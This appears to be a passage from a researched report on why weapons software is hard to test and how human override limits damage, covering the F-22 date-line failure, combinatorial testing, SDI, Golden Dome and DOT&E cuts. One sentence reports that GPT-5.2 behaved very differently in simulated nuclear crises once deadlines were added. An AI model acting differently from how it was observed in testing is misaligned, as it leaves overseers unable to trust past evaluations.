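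Testing weapons is still useful despite these results. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can measure more modest reliability, and are pessimistic only about systems that must fail less than once in ten million hours. They also show that a system which handles few inputs is easier to test. If each test took a tenth of a second, a system that handled ten inputs a second would need the full 1.14 million years, but one that handled a single input a day would need only 16 months. Even a weapon that rarely decides whether to fire would be harder to test than that, because each decision depends on a long stream of radar and radio data, which testers would have to reproduce.

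Militaries may also accept lower reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have weaker safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology protects the user from the enemy, while simple designs are better for safety from internal faults. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A modest requirement may still allow many deaths. Under a 1991 draft of British nuclear guidance, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. At that rate, a weapon with a million encounters would make 100 wrong attacks.

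### The F-22s at the date line

On 10 February 2007, twelve F-22 fighters left Hawaii for Okinawa, Japan, on the aircraft's first overseas deployment. According to Time, their satellite navigation and communications began to malfunction about a third of the way through the 12-hour flight. Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch* reports that six of the twelve were affected, while Scharre gives eight. The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) adds that several pilots tried and failed to restart their systems.

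The jets followed their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. Don Shepperd, the retired general whose television remarks were Scharre's source, said fuel systems had also failed. In the transcript reproduced in Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line*, he said the pilots could have been in real trouble if they had lost the tankers or met bad weather.

The jets had reached the International Date Line, and Time reports that nothing in their 1.7 million lines of code covered crossing it. iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* attributes the failure to the jump in longitude, from 179.99 degrees west to 180 degrees east, rather than to the change of date. If a program treats west as negative and subtracts one longitude from the next, a jet that has flown about a kilometre will seem to have moved 359.99 degrees. It is uncertain whether the F-22's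 software did this, because FlightGlobal reported that the Air Force at first confirmed only a navigation software problem. Engineers had a fix within days, and the Air Force installed it on the whole fleet of about 87 jets.

One well-designed simulated flight across the date line would probably have revealed the problem, so this failure had little to do with the 10²⁰ states. The date line is well known, but the testers apparently never chose to simulate crossing it. A larger sample of ordinary flights might not have helped, because the jets came from a base in Virginia. Three million flights over the American east coast without a failure would put the failure rate there below one in a million, but would not test how the software handled a Pacific crossing.

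### Testing a few factors at a time

If most failures need only one or two unusual conditions, testers can find them without trying every combination. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have built a method called combinatorial testing on this idea.

Three switches that can each be on or off have eight joint settings, but four tests cover every combination of positions for any two of them: all three off, only the first and second on, only the first and third on, and only the second and third on. The saving grows with the number of parts. In the weapon with 20 components, there are about 48 million ways to pick four components and a state for each. Each test covers 4,845 of these, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover them all. The computer that needed three million years to test every joint state would finish these tests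 in a fiftieth of a second.

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, 97 per cent involved faults that testing all pairs of settings could have found, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of failures, and none needed more than six. A similarly simple fault disabled the cruiser USS Yorktown when a zero in one database field crashed its network.

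NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in several studies, tests of all combinations of four to six factors found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It also says there is no guarantee of finding every defect.

The method assumes that testers know how many factors can combine to cause a failure. They can only estimate this from records of past failures, which may be biased because a failure that needs ten conditions at once rarely occurs and so rarely appears in them. A rare failure matters much more in a fleet that meets friendly aircraft millions of times.

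Testers must also list the right factors and choose the right values for each. If the F-22's testers had divided longitude into east and west and tried one point in each half, they would have covered both values without ever crossing the International Date Line. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, as weapons software often does. NIST has since developed ways to measure how many sequences a set of tests covers, which partly addresses this problem.

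The studies also counted cases in which software did something recognisably wrong. The Patriot's classification program worked as intended when the battery fired on the Tornado, so a combination test would have flagged the danger only if someone had decided beforehand that classifying a descending jet as a missile was a failure. Some of the eight contributory factors, such as the badly planned return route, were outside the software.

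### Proving the parts and their connections

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds in every state, without checking each one. Algebra can similarly show that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, without trying any particular pair.

Engineers can prove components correct separately and then prove that they fit together. They write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Then they check that each guarantee is strong enough for the components that rely on it. Twenty components have at most 190 pairwise connections, far fewer than 10²⁰.

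This approach suits interaction failures well. In the imaginary air defence battery, the tracking and firing programs together made a returning friendly aircraft a target. The firing program's contract would include the assumption that a fast, unlabelled object heading for the battery is never friendly. The tracking program can guarantee only that a labelled aircraft has identified itself recently. That guarantee does not support the assumption, so the proof fails and the engineers discover the flaw before anyone flies, but only if somebody has written the assumption down.

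Littlewood and Strigini identify two further problems with proofs. A proof can contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much less likely. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If engineers had described longitude as a number that changes smoothly, they might have produced a valid proof that the F-22's navigation worked, and the jets could still have failed at the date line.

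In 1993, two researchers thought that formal proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none where it had yet done so. Engineers now use some formal methods routinely, but NIST slides by Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak describe formal proofs as possible for some parts of autonomous systems but limited.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

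A safety argument, which engineers often call a safety case, combines evidence from tests, proofs, the developer's record and experience with similar products. Together, these sources can justify more confidence than any one of them.

Suppose a company's last eight weapons all proved safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no other information: after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes this is 90 per cent. Suppose also that a safe weapon attacks wrongly once in a million encounters and an unsafe one does so once in 1,000. A safe weapon will almost certainly pass 3,000 trials, while an unsafe one has a 5 per cent chance. If the new weapon passes, the probability that it is unsafe falls from 10 per cent to

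(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.997) ≈ 0.0055,

or about half a per cent. With the company's record behind them, 3,000 trials seem to have done much of the work of three million.

But most of that gain comes from assuming that only two failure rates are possible. A weapon that errs once in 100,000 encounters would pass the same trials 97 per cent of the time, so passing them is almost no evidence against that rate. The remaining chance that the weapon is unsafe, roughly half a per cent, also matters. An unsafe weapon would make 1,000 wrong attacks over a million encounters, so this small chance adds about 5.5 to the expected number, while the much likelier case that the weapon is safe adds only one.

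Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining evidence helps, but not dramatically. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe that the system meets that target before testing starts. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) hold that engineers can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt about a reliability claim.

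A safety argument is also weaker than it appears if all its evidence depends on one mistaken belief. If nobody at a company thinks of the International Date Line, it will be missing from the specification, the proof and the test plan, so consistency among the three will be weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Learned components and unknown enemies

All three methods become weaker when part of the weapon is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. In aviation, engineers check life-critical code by testing that each condition in it can independently change the decision it belongs to. This testing typically takes 85 per cent or more of the software budget, according to NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page updated in June 2026. A neural network's behaviour depends on connections formed in training, so it has no written conditions to test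 this way. NIST calls the testing and assurance of autonomous systems that include such networks "an unsolved problem".

NIST still recommends combinatorial testing here, because testers can vary the inputs without understanding the network. It describes a fatal crash of a self-driving car as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. Tests covering all combinations of four such factors could have included this combination. But people chose those factors after the crash, and a network may respond to features that no person would list. Scharre describes an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which networks classified images resembling static or wavy lines as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

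A proof cannot establish that the network recognises tanks correctly, because nobody has an exact definition of how a tank looks in every picture. It can still cover the software around the network, where an engineer can exactly define requirements such as "fires no more than ten missiles".

A safety argument relies partly on past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to how a learned system will act in new conditions. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises (2026), for example, anyone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have badly misjudged how it would behave in games with deadlines. Retraining also weakens the evidence, because the earlier trials without failures tested a different network.

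An unknown enemy undermines the statistics more directly, because the 3/*n* rule assumes that encounters in war resemble a random sample from the tests. An enemy who discovers a situation that makes the weapon fail can create it repeatedly, even if it came up only once in a million trials. Scharre lists several ways to do this, including sending false data and exploiting a weapon's predictable reactions. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there was no known solution to attacks that use specially made data to fool neural networks. Combinatorial testing can cover an enemy's jammer or decoy only if the testers know enough about it to include it.

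Some proofs hold whatever the enemy does. Engineers may be able to prove that a weapon will stop after ten shots whatever its sensors report, because stopping depends only on the weapon's own counter and launch controls. They cannot prove in the same way that the ten shots will hit the right targets, because that depends on what the enemy puts in front of the sensors.

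## What military tests can and cannot reproduce

Calculations based on the number of tests assume that testers can create encounters like those in a war. Militaries try to approximate these conditions by testing a weapon in stages, from single components to a complete unit operated by ordinary soldiers. The later stages can reveal more interactions but are slow and expensive.

### From the laboratory to the range

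In developmental tests, engineers check whether a weapon meets its technical specification. In operational tests, military crews use it in conditions that resemble combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the American campaign group Project On Government Oversight, says operational testing is meant to establish whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification.

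The imaginary air defence battery described earlier mistakes a returning friendly aircraft for a missile if the aircraft briefly loses its signal behind a hill. Its tracking and firing programs would each pass separate developmental tests. Engineers would then connect the two in a laboratory and feed them radar data. This would expose the flaw only if somebody had thought to include a friendly aircraft that lost its signal on its way home.

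A simulation can run thousands of flights. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, describes the Joint Simulation Environment, where testers can evaluate the F-35 fighter in combat that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage on an open range. It was hard to build because decision-makers had to be able to trust that it matched reality. In the battery's case, a simulated hill would hide the jet's signal only if a programmer had made hills block radio waves. Schmidt and his co-authors think that simulation cannot yet replace live trials, and that an unchecked model can create false confidence.

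A live trial uses real hills, radios and jets, so nobody has to model them. It could also reveal interference between neighbouring radars, which may have caused the Patriots' false tracks in 2003, even if nobody had predicted it. A flat, empty test range is safer, but it cannot reproduce what happens when a jet disappears behind a hill.

An operational test probably offers the best chance of finding the flaw, because pilots might choose their own way home and fly along a valley. It also includes the crew's habits and orders. But no test before the 2003 invasion would likely have covered the order that led to Lieutenant White's death, because commanders put the launchers on standby only after the war had begun.

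Organisations also sometimes resist realistic tests. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* describes an Air Force officer who struggled for years to get the Army to fire live anti-tank weapons at its Bradley armoured vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in battle.

The timing of tests also matters, because a bad connection between two parts is much easier to fix in the design than in a finished weapon. In December 2025 GAO reviewed the Pentagon's test policies against four good practices, including involving testers early and testing repeatedly. It found these practices largely missing from the rules for the programmes that account for most weapons spending. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

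### What a trial leaves out

An enemy's radars, jammers and software are secret, so testers have to use substitutes based only on what intelligence services have found out. The enemy can also change the real systems on the first day of a war. As Schmidt and colleagues write, "No test fully anticipates a wily opponent". Even known threats can be hard to imitate. The Pentagon deployed parts of Ground-based Midcourse Defense, its system for stopping intercontinental missiles, on a hurried schedule. According to Aerospace America's *The R&D decisions that will shape the success of Golden Dome*, the realism of the test targets lagged behind, and GAO recorded considerable redesigns after the partial deployment.

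A trial is also much smaller than a war, and some failures depend on size. Suppose a battery's computer receives new radar data once a second and compares every track with every other track to find duplicates. With *n* tracks, that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. At 0.02 milliseconds each, the work grows like this:

| Tracks | Comparisons | Time needed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.004 |
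| 100 | 4,950 | 0.099 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 0.897 |
| 400 | 79,800 | 1.596 |

A trial with 20 aircraft would not reveal the problem, because the comparison takes less than half a per cent of the available time. The computer can keep up with at most 316 tracks. At 400, each batch of data takes 1.6 seconds to process but a new one arrives every second, so by the tenth batch the crew's display is about seven seconds old. A jet flying at 250 metres per second would then be 1.7 kilometres from where the display shows it, even though the radar works and the program runs as written. Testers who know about the comparison can easily feed the computer 400 artificial tracks, but they are much less likely to catch a limit that nobody has noticed.

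Allied forces add further software versions and faults. To reproduce the loss of the Tornado in 2003, a trial would have needed a British jet whose IFF had failed without warning, an American battery without its usual communications and the return route planned for that war. Exercise organisers would normally want to repair such faults before starting. Schmidt and his colleagues warn that failures in linked forces often appear "at the seams", where one system meets another.

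### Why each update reopens the question

Even a perfect trial would cover only the software versions used in it. The US Navy updated its Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, and Schmidt and colleagues describe a military that wants to reprogram weapons within weeks, days or even hours. Speed matters because an update may correct a dangerous fault or counter a new enemy tactic. At Dhahran in 1991, the corrected Patriot software arrived too late.

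After changing software, engineers usually rerun their earlier tests, a practice called regression testing. This catches updates that break something the tests cover, but it is less useful for finding new interactions, because nobody has written tests for them.

A weapon can become unsafe even if its own software stays the same. Suppose a ship drops an aircraft's "friendly" label after ten seconds without a position report, and friendly aircraft report every five seconds. An update then makes the aircraft report every fifteen seconds, to give an enemy fewer transmissions to detect. The update works, but the ship's unchanged software now drops each friendly aircraft's label for five seconds out of every fifteen.

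If each of 20 linked systems receives four updates a year, the force as a whole changes 80 times a year, or about once every four and a half days. A month-long operational test would involve seven or eight versions of the force, counting the one in place at the start. Commanders can forbid updates during the test, but unless they keep the ban in place afterward, the force that goes to war will differ from the one they tested.

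Retraining a neural network is harder to check than an ordinary software update. When programmers change ten lines of code, they can read those lines and look for other parts of the program that rely on them, although they apparently missed some in the Dhahran case. Retraining can change connections throughout the network, including those behind decisions that had already passed testing. A network that has learned to recognise a new enemy drone may have become slightly worse at recognising a friendly one. Engineers can usefully compare the old and new networks on the same stored images, but the comparison won't cover situations missing from those images.

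Schmidt and his colleagues cite a Defense Science Board study that found the gap between fielding and testing was widening. Among other changes, they propose letting validated evidence from developmental tests count towards operational findings. This would save time, but developmental tests of separate components reveal the least about interactions, so the change would probably help most with faults inside a single component.

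### The drone boats off California

In July 2025 the US Navy held a trial off California to showcase the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. Reuters reported on 20 August that one boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic built the stalled boat and its competitor BlackSea Technologies built the moving one, according to DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave before riding up onto the other.

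Weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, an accident with a BlackSea boat under tow had thrown the captain of a support boat into the water.

TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which draws on the Reuters investigation, lists software problems, communication failures and human error as causes. It also mentions a need for better coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. That sounds like an interaction failure, although it is unclear why the BlackSea boat did not avoid a stationary one. Either company could have tested its own boat for months without meeting a competitor's boat that stopped in its path.

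The accidents are fair evidence that the boats were not ready, but also that trials work, because the Navy discovered the problems in peacetime, before it depended on the boats. By contrast, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American fighters in March 2026, the mistake came to light in operations. A series of trials without failures could mean that the testers had chosen easy conditions. The July trial was a showcase, so its conditions were probably not especially hard, and a failure there suggests that more would appear in rough seas or under jamming. How much the Navy gained depends on whether it found the causes and then repeated the trials.

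### Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Some weapons cannot be tested realistically. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Its computers would have to detect an attack, distinguish warheads from decoys, assign weapons to the warheads and check whether each shot had succeeded.

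David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, joined a Pentagon panel on computing for SDI. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight essays with his letter. He argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software.

A few tests reveal less about software than about the products of older kinds of engineering, such as bridges. If a bridge safely carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes, it will almost certainly carry 15, because a small change in the load causes a small change in the strain. Engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. But a program can work with 10 inputs and with 20 and still crash with 15, because a single condition in the code may make it run different instructions.

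Software becomes reliable largely through use and correction. Parnas recalled that programmers travelled by helicopter to Navy ships to modify programs, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. SDI's programmers would have no such opportunity, because nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test the system, and a real one would be over too quickly for them to correct anything.

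Other features of SDI made it even harder to test. The software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change both on the day of an attack. The attack might disable part of the network, so nobody could predict which sensors, computers and weapons would still be working together. Different teams would also keep modifying those parts independently.

Parnas did not think backups would solve the problem. He had seen software cope well with failures only when the failures were predictable, rare and independent, and when the system had spare capacity and could tolerate a missed deadline. SDI met none of these conditions. Mathematical proof would not solve the problem either, because the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and nobody had a trustworthy specification to check SDI's software against.

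He also expected that people would have little chance to intervene during the battle, so an override would not have made up for the missing tests. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that people could not know whether the software would work, because it could not be verified through actual use. It might have worked, but Reagan wanted to eliminate the fear of nuclear weapons, and a country that did not trust its defence could hardly stop relying on the threat of retaliation.

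Some computer scientists who defended SDI argued that no law of their field rules out reliable software just because it cannot be tested in wartime. They pointed to AT&T's telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines. An official in the strategic defence office conceded that existing programming methods would probably not be reliable enough, but said that SDI was a research programme looking for better ones. He was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Before a Senate subcommittee, Parnas and some of his critics also debated the prospects for realistic testing, according to the press report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*.

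The defenders were right that large programs can work, but telephone switching software is a limited guide to weapons software. Engineers can watch switching software handle real calls and then correct it, and a few dropped calls are tolerable while they find a fault. Simulation does not fully resolve Parnas's objection either, because the programmers who write the simulation have to guess the same enemy behaviour as those who write the weapon's software.

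His argument is weaker against a more modest defence. A system that only has to stop a few missiles from a small country, or make a large attacker less sure of success, could be worth having even if nobody could guarantee that it would work. But an untested defence might attack something harmless, such as a rocket carrying a satellite, and a modest goal does not reduce that danger.

Twenty years later, Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, still counted the software argument among the main objections to missile defence.

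### Golden Dome

The United States is planning another national shield, Golden Dome, which would link sensors and weapons on the ground and in space. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports that the first stage, due by 2028, should protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or one meant to eliminate U.S. leadership. That stage may consist largely of existing systems, so Parnas's argument applies more strongly to the full version, due by 2035.

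An Army general told reporters that the network should be able to use "any sensor, best shooter", along with any suitable command system. This flexibility makes the defence harder to disable but multiplies the connections to test. Ten sensors, five command centres and ten types of interceptor, for example, would create 500 possible routes from detection to launch.

Officials seem well aware that the connections matter. The first large Golden Dome tests concentrated on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). One took place in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's vice director, said the tests covered the largest distances yet and added, "We want to learn where failure is so we can build to success." He promised bigger and more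 complex tests over the following year, although they depend on funding from Congress.

Testing the links this early is sensible. It can show whether a warning from one service's radar reaches another service's launcher, but not how the software would cope with hundreds of real missiles and unfamiliar decoys. Twelve companies are developing space-based interceptors, and ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* sets out the four tests they must pass. They test components first, then build something that can go into space, then prove that it works there, and show that it works with the rest of Golden Dome only in the last test.

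Few if any people in the current debate seem to cite Parnas by name, but parts of his argument have reappeared. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) calls for testing the system from end to end and cites a $327 million Mars probe that was lost in 1999 because one program on the ground used imperial units and another used metric. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, lists eight earlier American missile defence programmes and says none was shown to be effective in a real battle. Most were never fully deployed, so this is weak evidence that they would have failed, but it fits Parnas's point that a country may never find out beforehand whether such a system works.

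Other critics worry more about who will check the results. In Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?*, David Wright objects that the Pentagon exempted Golden Dome from the usual "fly before you buy" rules and cut the office that would have overseen its tests. Senator Mark Kelly raised both the project's difficulty and the planned cuts at a June 2025 hearing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Kelly pushes Hegseth on Golden Dome reality, cutting Pentagon testers* (2025).

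### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Wright and Kelly were defending the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created it in 1983 as an independent check on the armed services, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. It approves the test plans for the weapons it oversees, confirms that the tests took place and evaluates the results.

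On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best weapons quickly. *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that he also expected to save $300 million a year.

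GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

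Published figures for the size of the office before the cuts vary. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites the same GAO review but reports 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The table may leave out some or all of the posts in two directorates that the office abolished, one of which covered space and missile defence. All the counts give 30 posts after the cuts, and the table shows 45 by January 2026.

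The office also oversaw fewer weapon programmes, down from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Based on the table's figures, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, if the list stayed at 173.

That modest rise does not reflect the loss of expertise and outside help. Staff told GAO they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

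Nobody has yet measured an effect on the weapons themselves. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem. A year is a short time for such a problem to emerge, and if weaker oversight leads to a missed test, there may be no record of what the test would have found. The staff who described the risk have an interest in a larger office, but they are also best placed to notice gaps in their own work.

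Outsiders now have less information to judge by. In a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress wrote that the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. They also wrote that, as of May, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

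## How human override limits the damage of a failure

Some faults will go undetected no matter how much a weapon is tested, and the harm they do depends heavily on how long the weapon keeps attacking after it fails. A person who can override the weapon may prevent later wrong attacks even if they can't prevent the first.

### A formula for the damage

Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before anyone corrects it. He lists the factors that determine it without combining them. A simple way to combine most of them is

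*D* = *N* × *h* × min(*m*, *r* × *t*),

where *N* is the number of weapons that fail together, *h* is the average harm from one wrong attack, *m* is the number of missiles each weapon carries, *r* is the rate of fire and *t* is the time until someone stops the weapon. The last term is the smaller of *m* and *r* × *t*, because a weapon stops firing when someone halts it or when it runs out of missiles, whichever comes first.

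Suppose an air defence battery with eight missiles starts mistaking friendly aircraft for incoming missiles. It fires one missile immediately and another every 15 seconds, and its crew needs 60 seconds to stop it. By then it has fired four of its eight missiles at friendly aircraft. If 100 such batteries share the flaw and meet the same trigger at once, they make 400 wrong attacks.

| Control | Wrong attacks by one battery | Wrong attacks by 100 batteries |
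|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot and stops after one mistake | At most 1 | At most 100 |
| A person supervises and needs 60 seconds to stop the battery | 4 | 400 |
| Nobody can reach the battery | 8 | 800 |

Supervision helps here only because the crew needs 60 seconds to intervene and the battery takes 105 seconds to fire all eight missiles. A crew that needed two minutes would prevent nothing. If the battery fired every five seconds, it would launch all eight missiles in 35 seconds, and a crew that needed 60 would also be too late.

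It also matters which part of the delay a military shortens. Suppose the crew takes 40 seconds to notice the problem and 15 to decide what to do, and the command takes another five to reach the weapon. An instant radio link would not prevent any launches, because the fourth missile would still leave before the command arrived. If the crew noticed the problem in 20 seconds instead, the command would arrive in time to stop that missile.

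The 100 batteries might also meet the trigger at different times. If the first crew worked out what had happened and warned the others before their batteries failed, the total could stay at four. Override probably helps most against a shared flaw in this situation, although it requires good communications and someone with the authority to stop the whole fleet.

### What approval of each shot adds

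The table's figure of one wrong attack assumes that the operator learns the result of each shot before approving the next. With distant targets, that may take several minutes. An operator who doesn't know the result can still refuse a target that looks wrong.

Suppose the operator approves each wrong target with probability *q*, and shuts the battery down the first time he refuses one. The battery makes its first wrong attack with probability *q*, its second with probability *q*², and so on, so the average number from eight missiles is

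*q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁸.

| Share of wrong targets the operator approves | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 5.1 |
| 100% | 8.0 |

An operator who approves nine out of ten wrong targets therefore allows more damage than the supervisor who needs a minute to react. On these figures, requiring approval limits damage better than relying on that supervisor only if the operator refuses at least one in six wrong targets. The calculation also assumes that each decision is independent, but if every target carries the same false label, an operator who accepts the first is likely to accept the rest.

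Scharre cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as evidence that people limit the damage of a failure. He writes that humans were involved in both shootdowns, but that they regained control quickly and kept single incidents from turning into mass fratricide. He thinks the conditions that led to Lieutenant White's death were too rare to have come up again, but that those that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew probably would have recurred. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

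This is plausible, but Scharre is comparing the war with a hypothetical one. The Tornado was lost about three days into the invasion. If a fully automatic Patriot force had made one such error every three days, it would have shot down about ten aircraft in a month. That rate is little better than a guess because it is based on one event, but it suggests a steady loss of aircraft, with days between errors in which commanders could act, as they did after the Tornado was lost.

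### Four weapons against radar

Scharre compares four anti-radar weapons to separate the effect of human approval from the effects of other limits on a weapon. He supposes that all four have the same sensor and targeting software, and that the software has started mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The first is the HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile), which an aircraft launches at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, according to Scharre's 2016 figures, and can attack the wrong object only if that object lies in the narrow area the missile scans in that time. The crew can't recall it, but they can choose not to launch another.

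The second is the Harpy. It is also a single-use weapon, but it searches a wide area for a long time, so it is more likely to come across something it will misidentify.

The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. One sends a human controller a picture of each radar it finds, and the controller must approve the attack. The other attacks without human approval, and Scharre suggests it might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

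An example with invented numbers illustrates the combined effect of these differences. Suppose that once every ten hours, on average, a sensor searching a wide area detects a friendly radar it would attack. Each drone carries four missiles, flies for 24 hours and finds no enemy radars, and the controller rejects nine out of ten wrong targets.

| Weapon | Search time | What a person decides | Average wrong attacks per flight |
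|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | Which radar to attack | Less than 0.01 |
| Harpy | 2.5 hours | Which area to search | 0.2 |
| Drone with approval | 24 hours | Whether to attack each target | 0.2 |
| Drone without approval | 24 hours | Which area to search | 2.3 |

Human approval reduces the drone's errors about tenfold. Scharre says it limits the drone's potential damage "like a HARM", which is true of any single attack. Over a long flight, though, the drone still makes about as many wrong attacks as the Harpy, because it has much longer to find wrong targets. The HARM is safest in this example mainly because it flies briefly and searches a small area, limits that would still apply if the person who launched it stopped paying attention.

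The four weapons also differ in what the person launching them decides. A pilot choosing a radar for a HARM to attack can consider whether the radar is in a town, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only the area as a whole. Launching a Harpy is clearly a decision to use force, since it never comes back. But a military could send a drone that can return on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has started. If the drone could attack without approval, it might start the fighting.

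### Three jobs for one person

Scharre separates three roles a person can have in an attack. An essential operator does something the weapon can't do for itself, such as steering. A moral agent judges whether the attack is justified. A fail-safe watches for failures or changed circumstances and stops the attack if necessary.

On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, two American F-15E jets were sent to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. A weapons officer in one of them steered an AGM-130, a guided weapon with an infrared camera in its nose, towards coordinates from headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

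A satellite-guided bomb needs no one to steer it, but its crew could still act as moral agents and as a fail-safe if they could see the target and call off the bomb in flight. Airliners already work somewhat like this, with software doing much of the flying and pilots ready to take over. Scharre expects machines to replace humans as essential operators in many tasks, often with better accuracy, but thinks the roles of moral agent and fail-safe will be far harder to automate.

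The roles are harder to separate in practice than this suggests. The weapons officer saw the church because he was using the camera to steer. If the weapon had used satellite guidance, its designers might have left out the camera and radio link to save money, and he would then have had no way to discover the mistake. A military that automates the steering therefore has to deliberately keep the equipment the fail-safe needs.

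### C-RAM and looser coupling

Scharre considers the C-RAM base defence system close to the right combination of software and human judgement. Friendly aircraft often fly over American bases, so the software marks a zone around each aircraft that the gun must not fire into. The operator who approves each target also checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

Requiring a person to approve each engagement loosens the coupling between engagements, because the system has to wait before it fires again. During the wait, the person may hear from a pilot or notice that no rocket landed. The wait helps only if such information can arrive before the person approves, so an operator who approves ten targets in ten seconds loosens the coupling very little.

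Each approval also covers a whole burst of fire. At an exercise described by the U.S. Army (2013), the gun fired 300 rounds in four seconds, too fast for anyone to assess one round before the next was fired. In the damage formula, the harm from one attack is therefore the harm from a whole burst.

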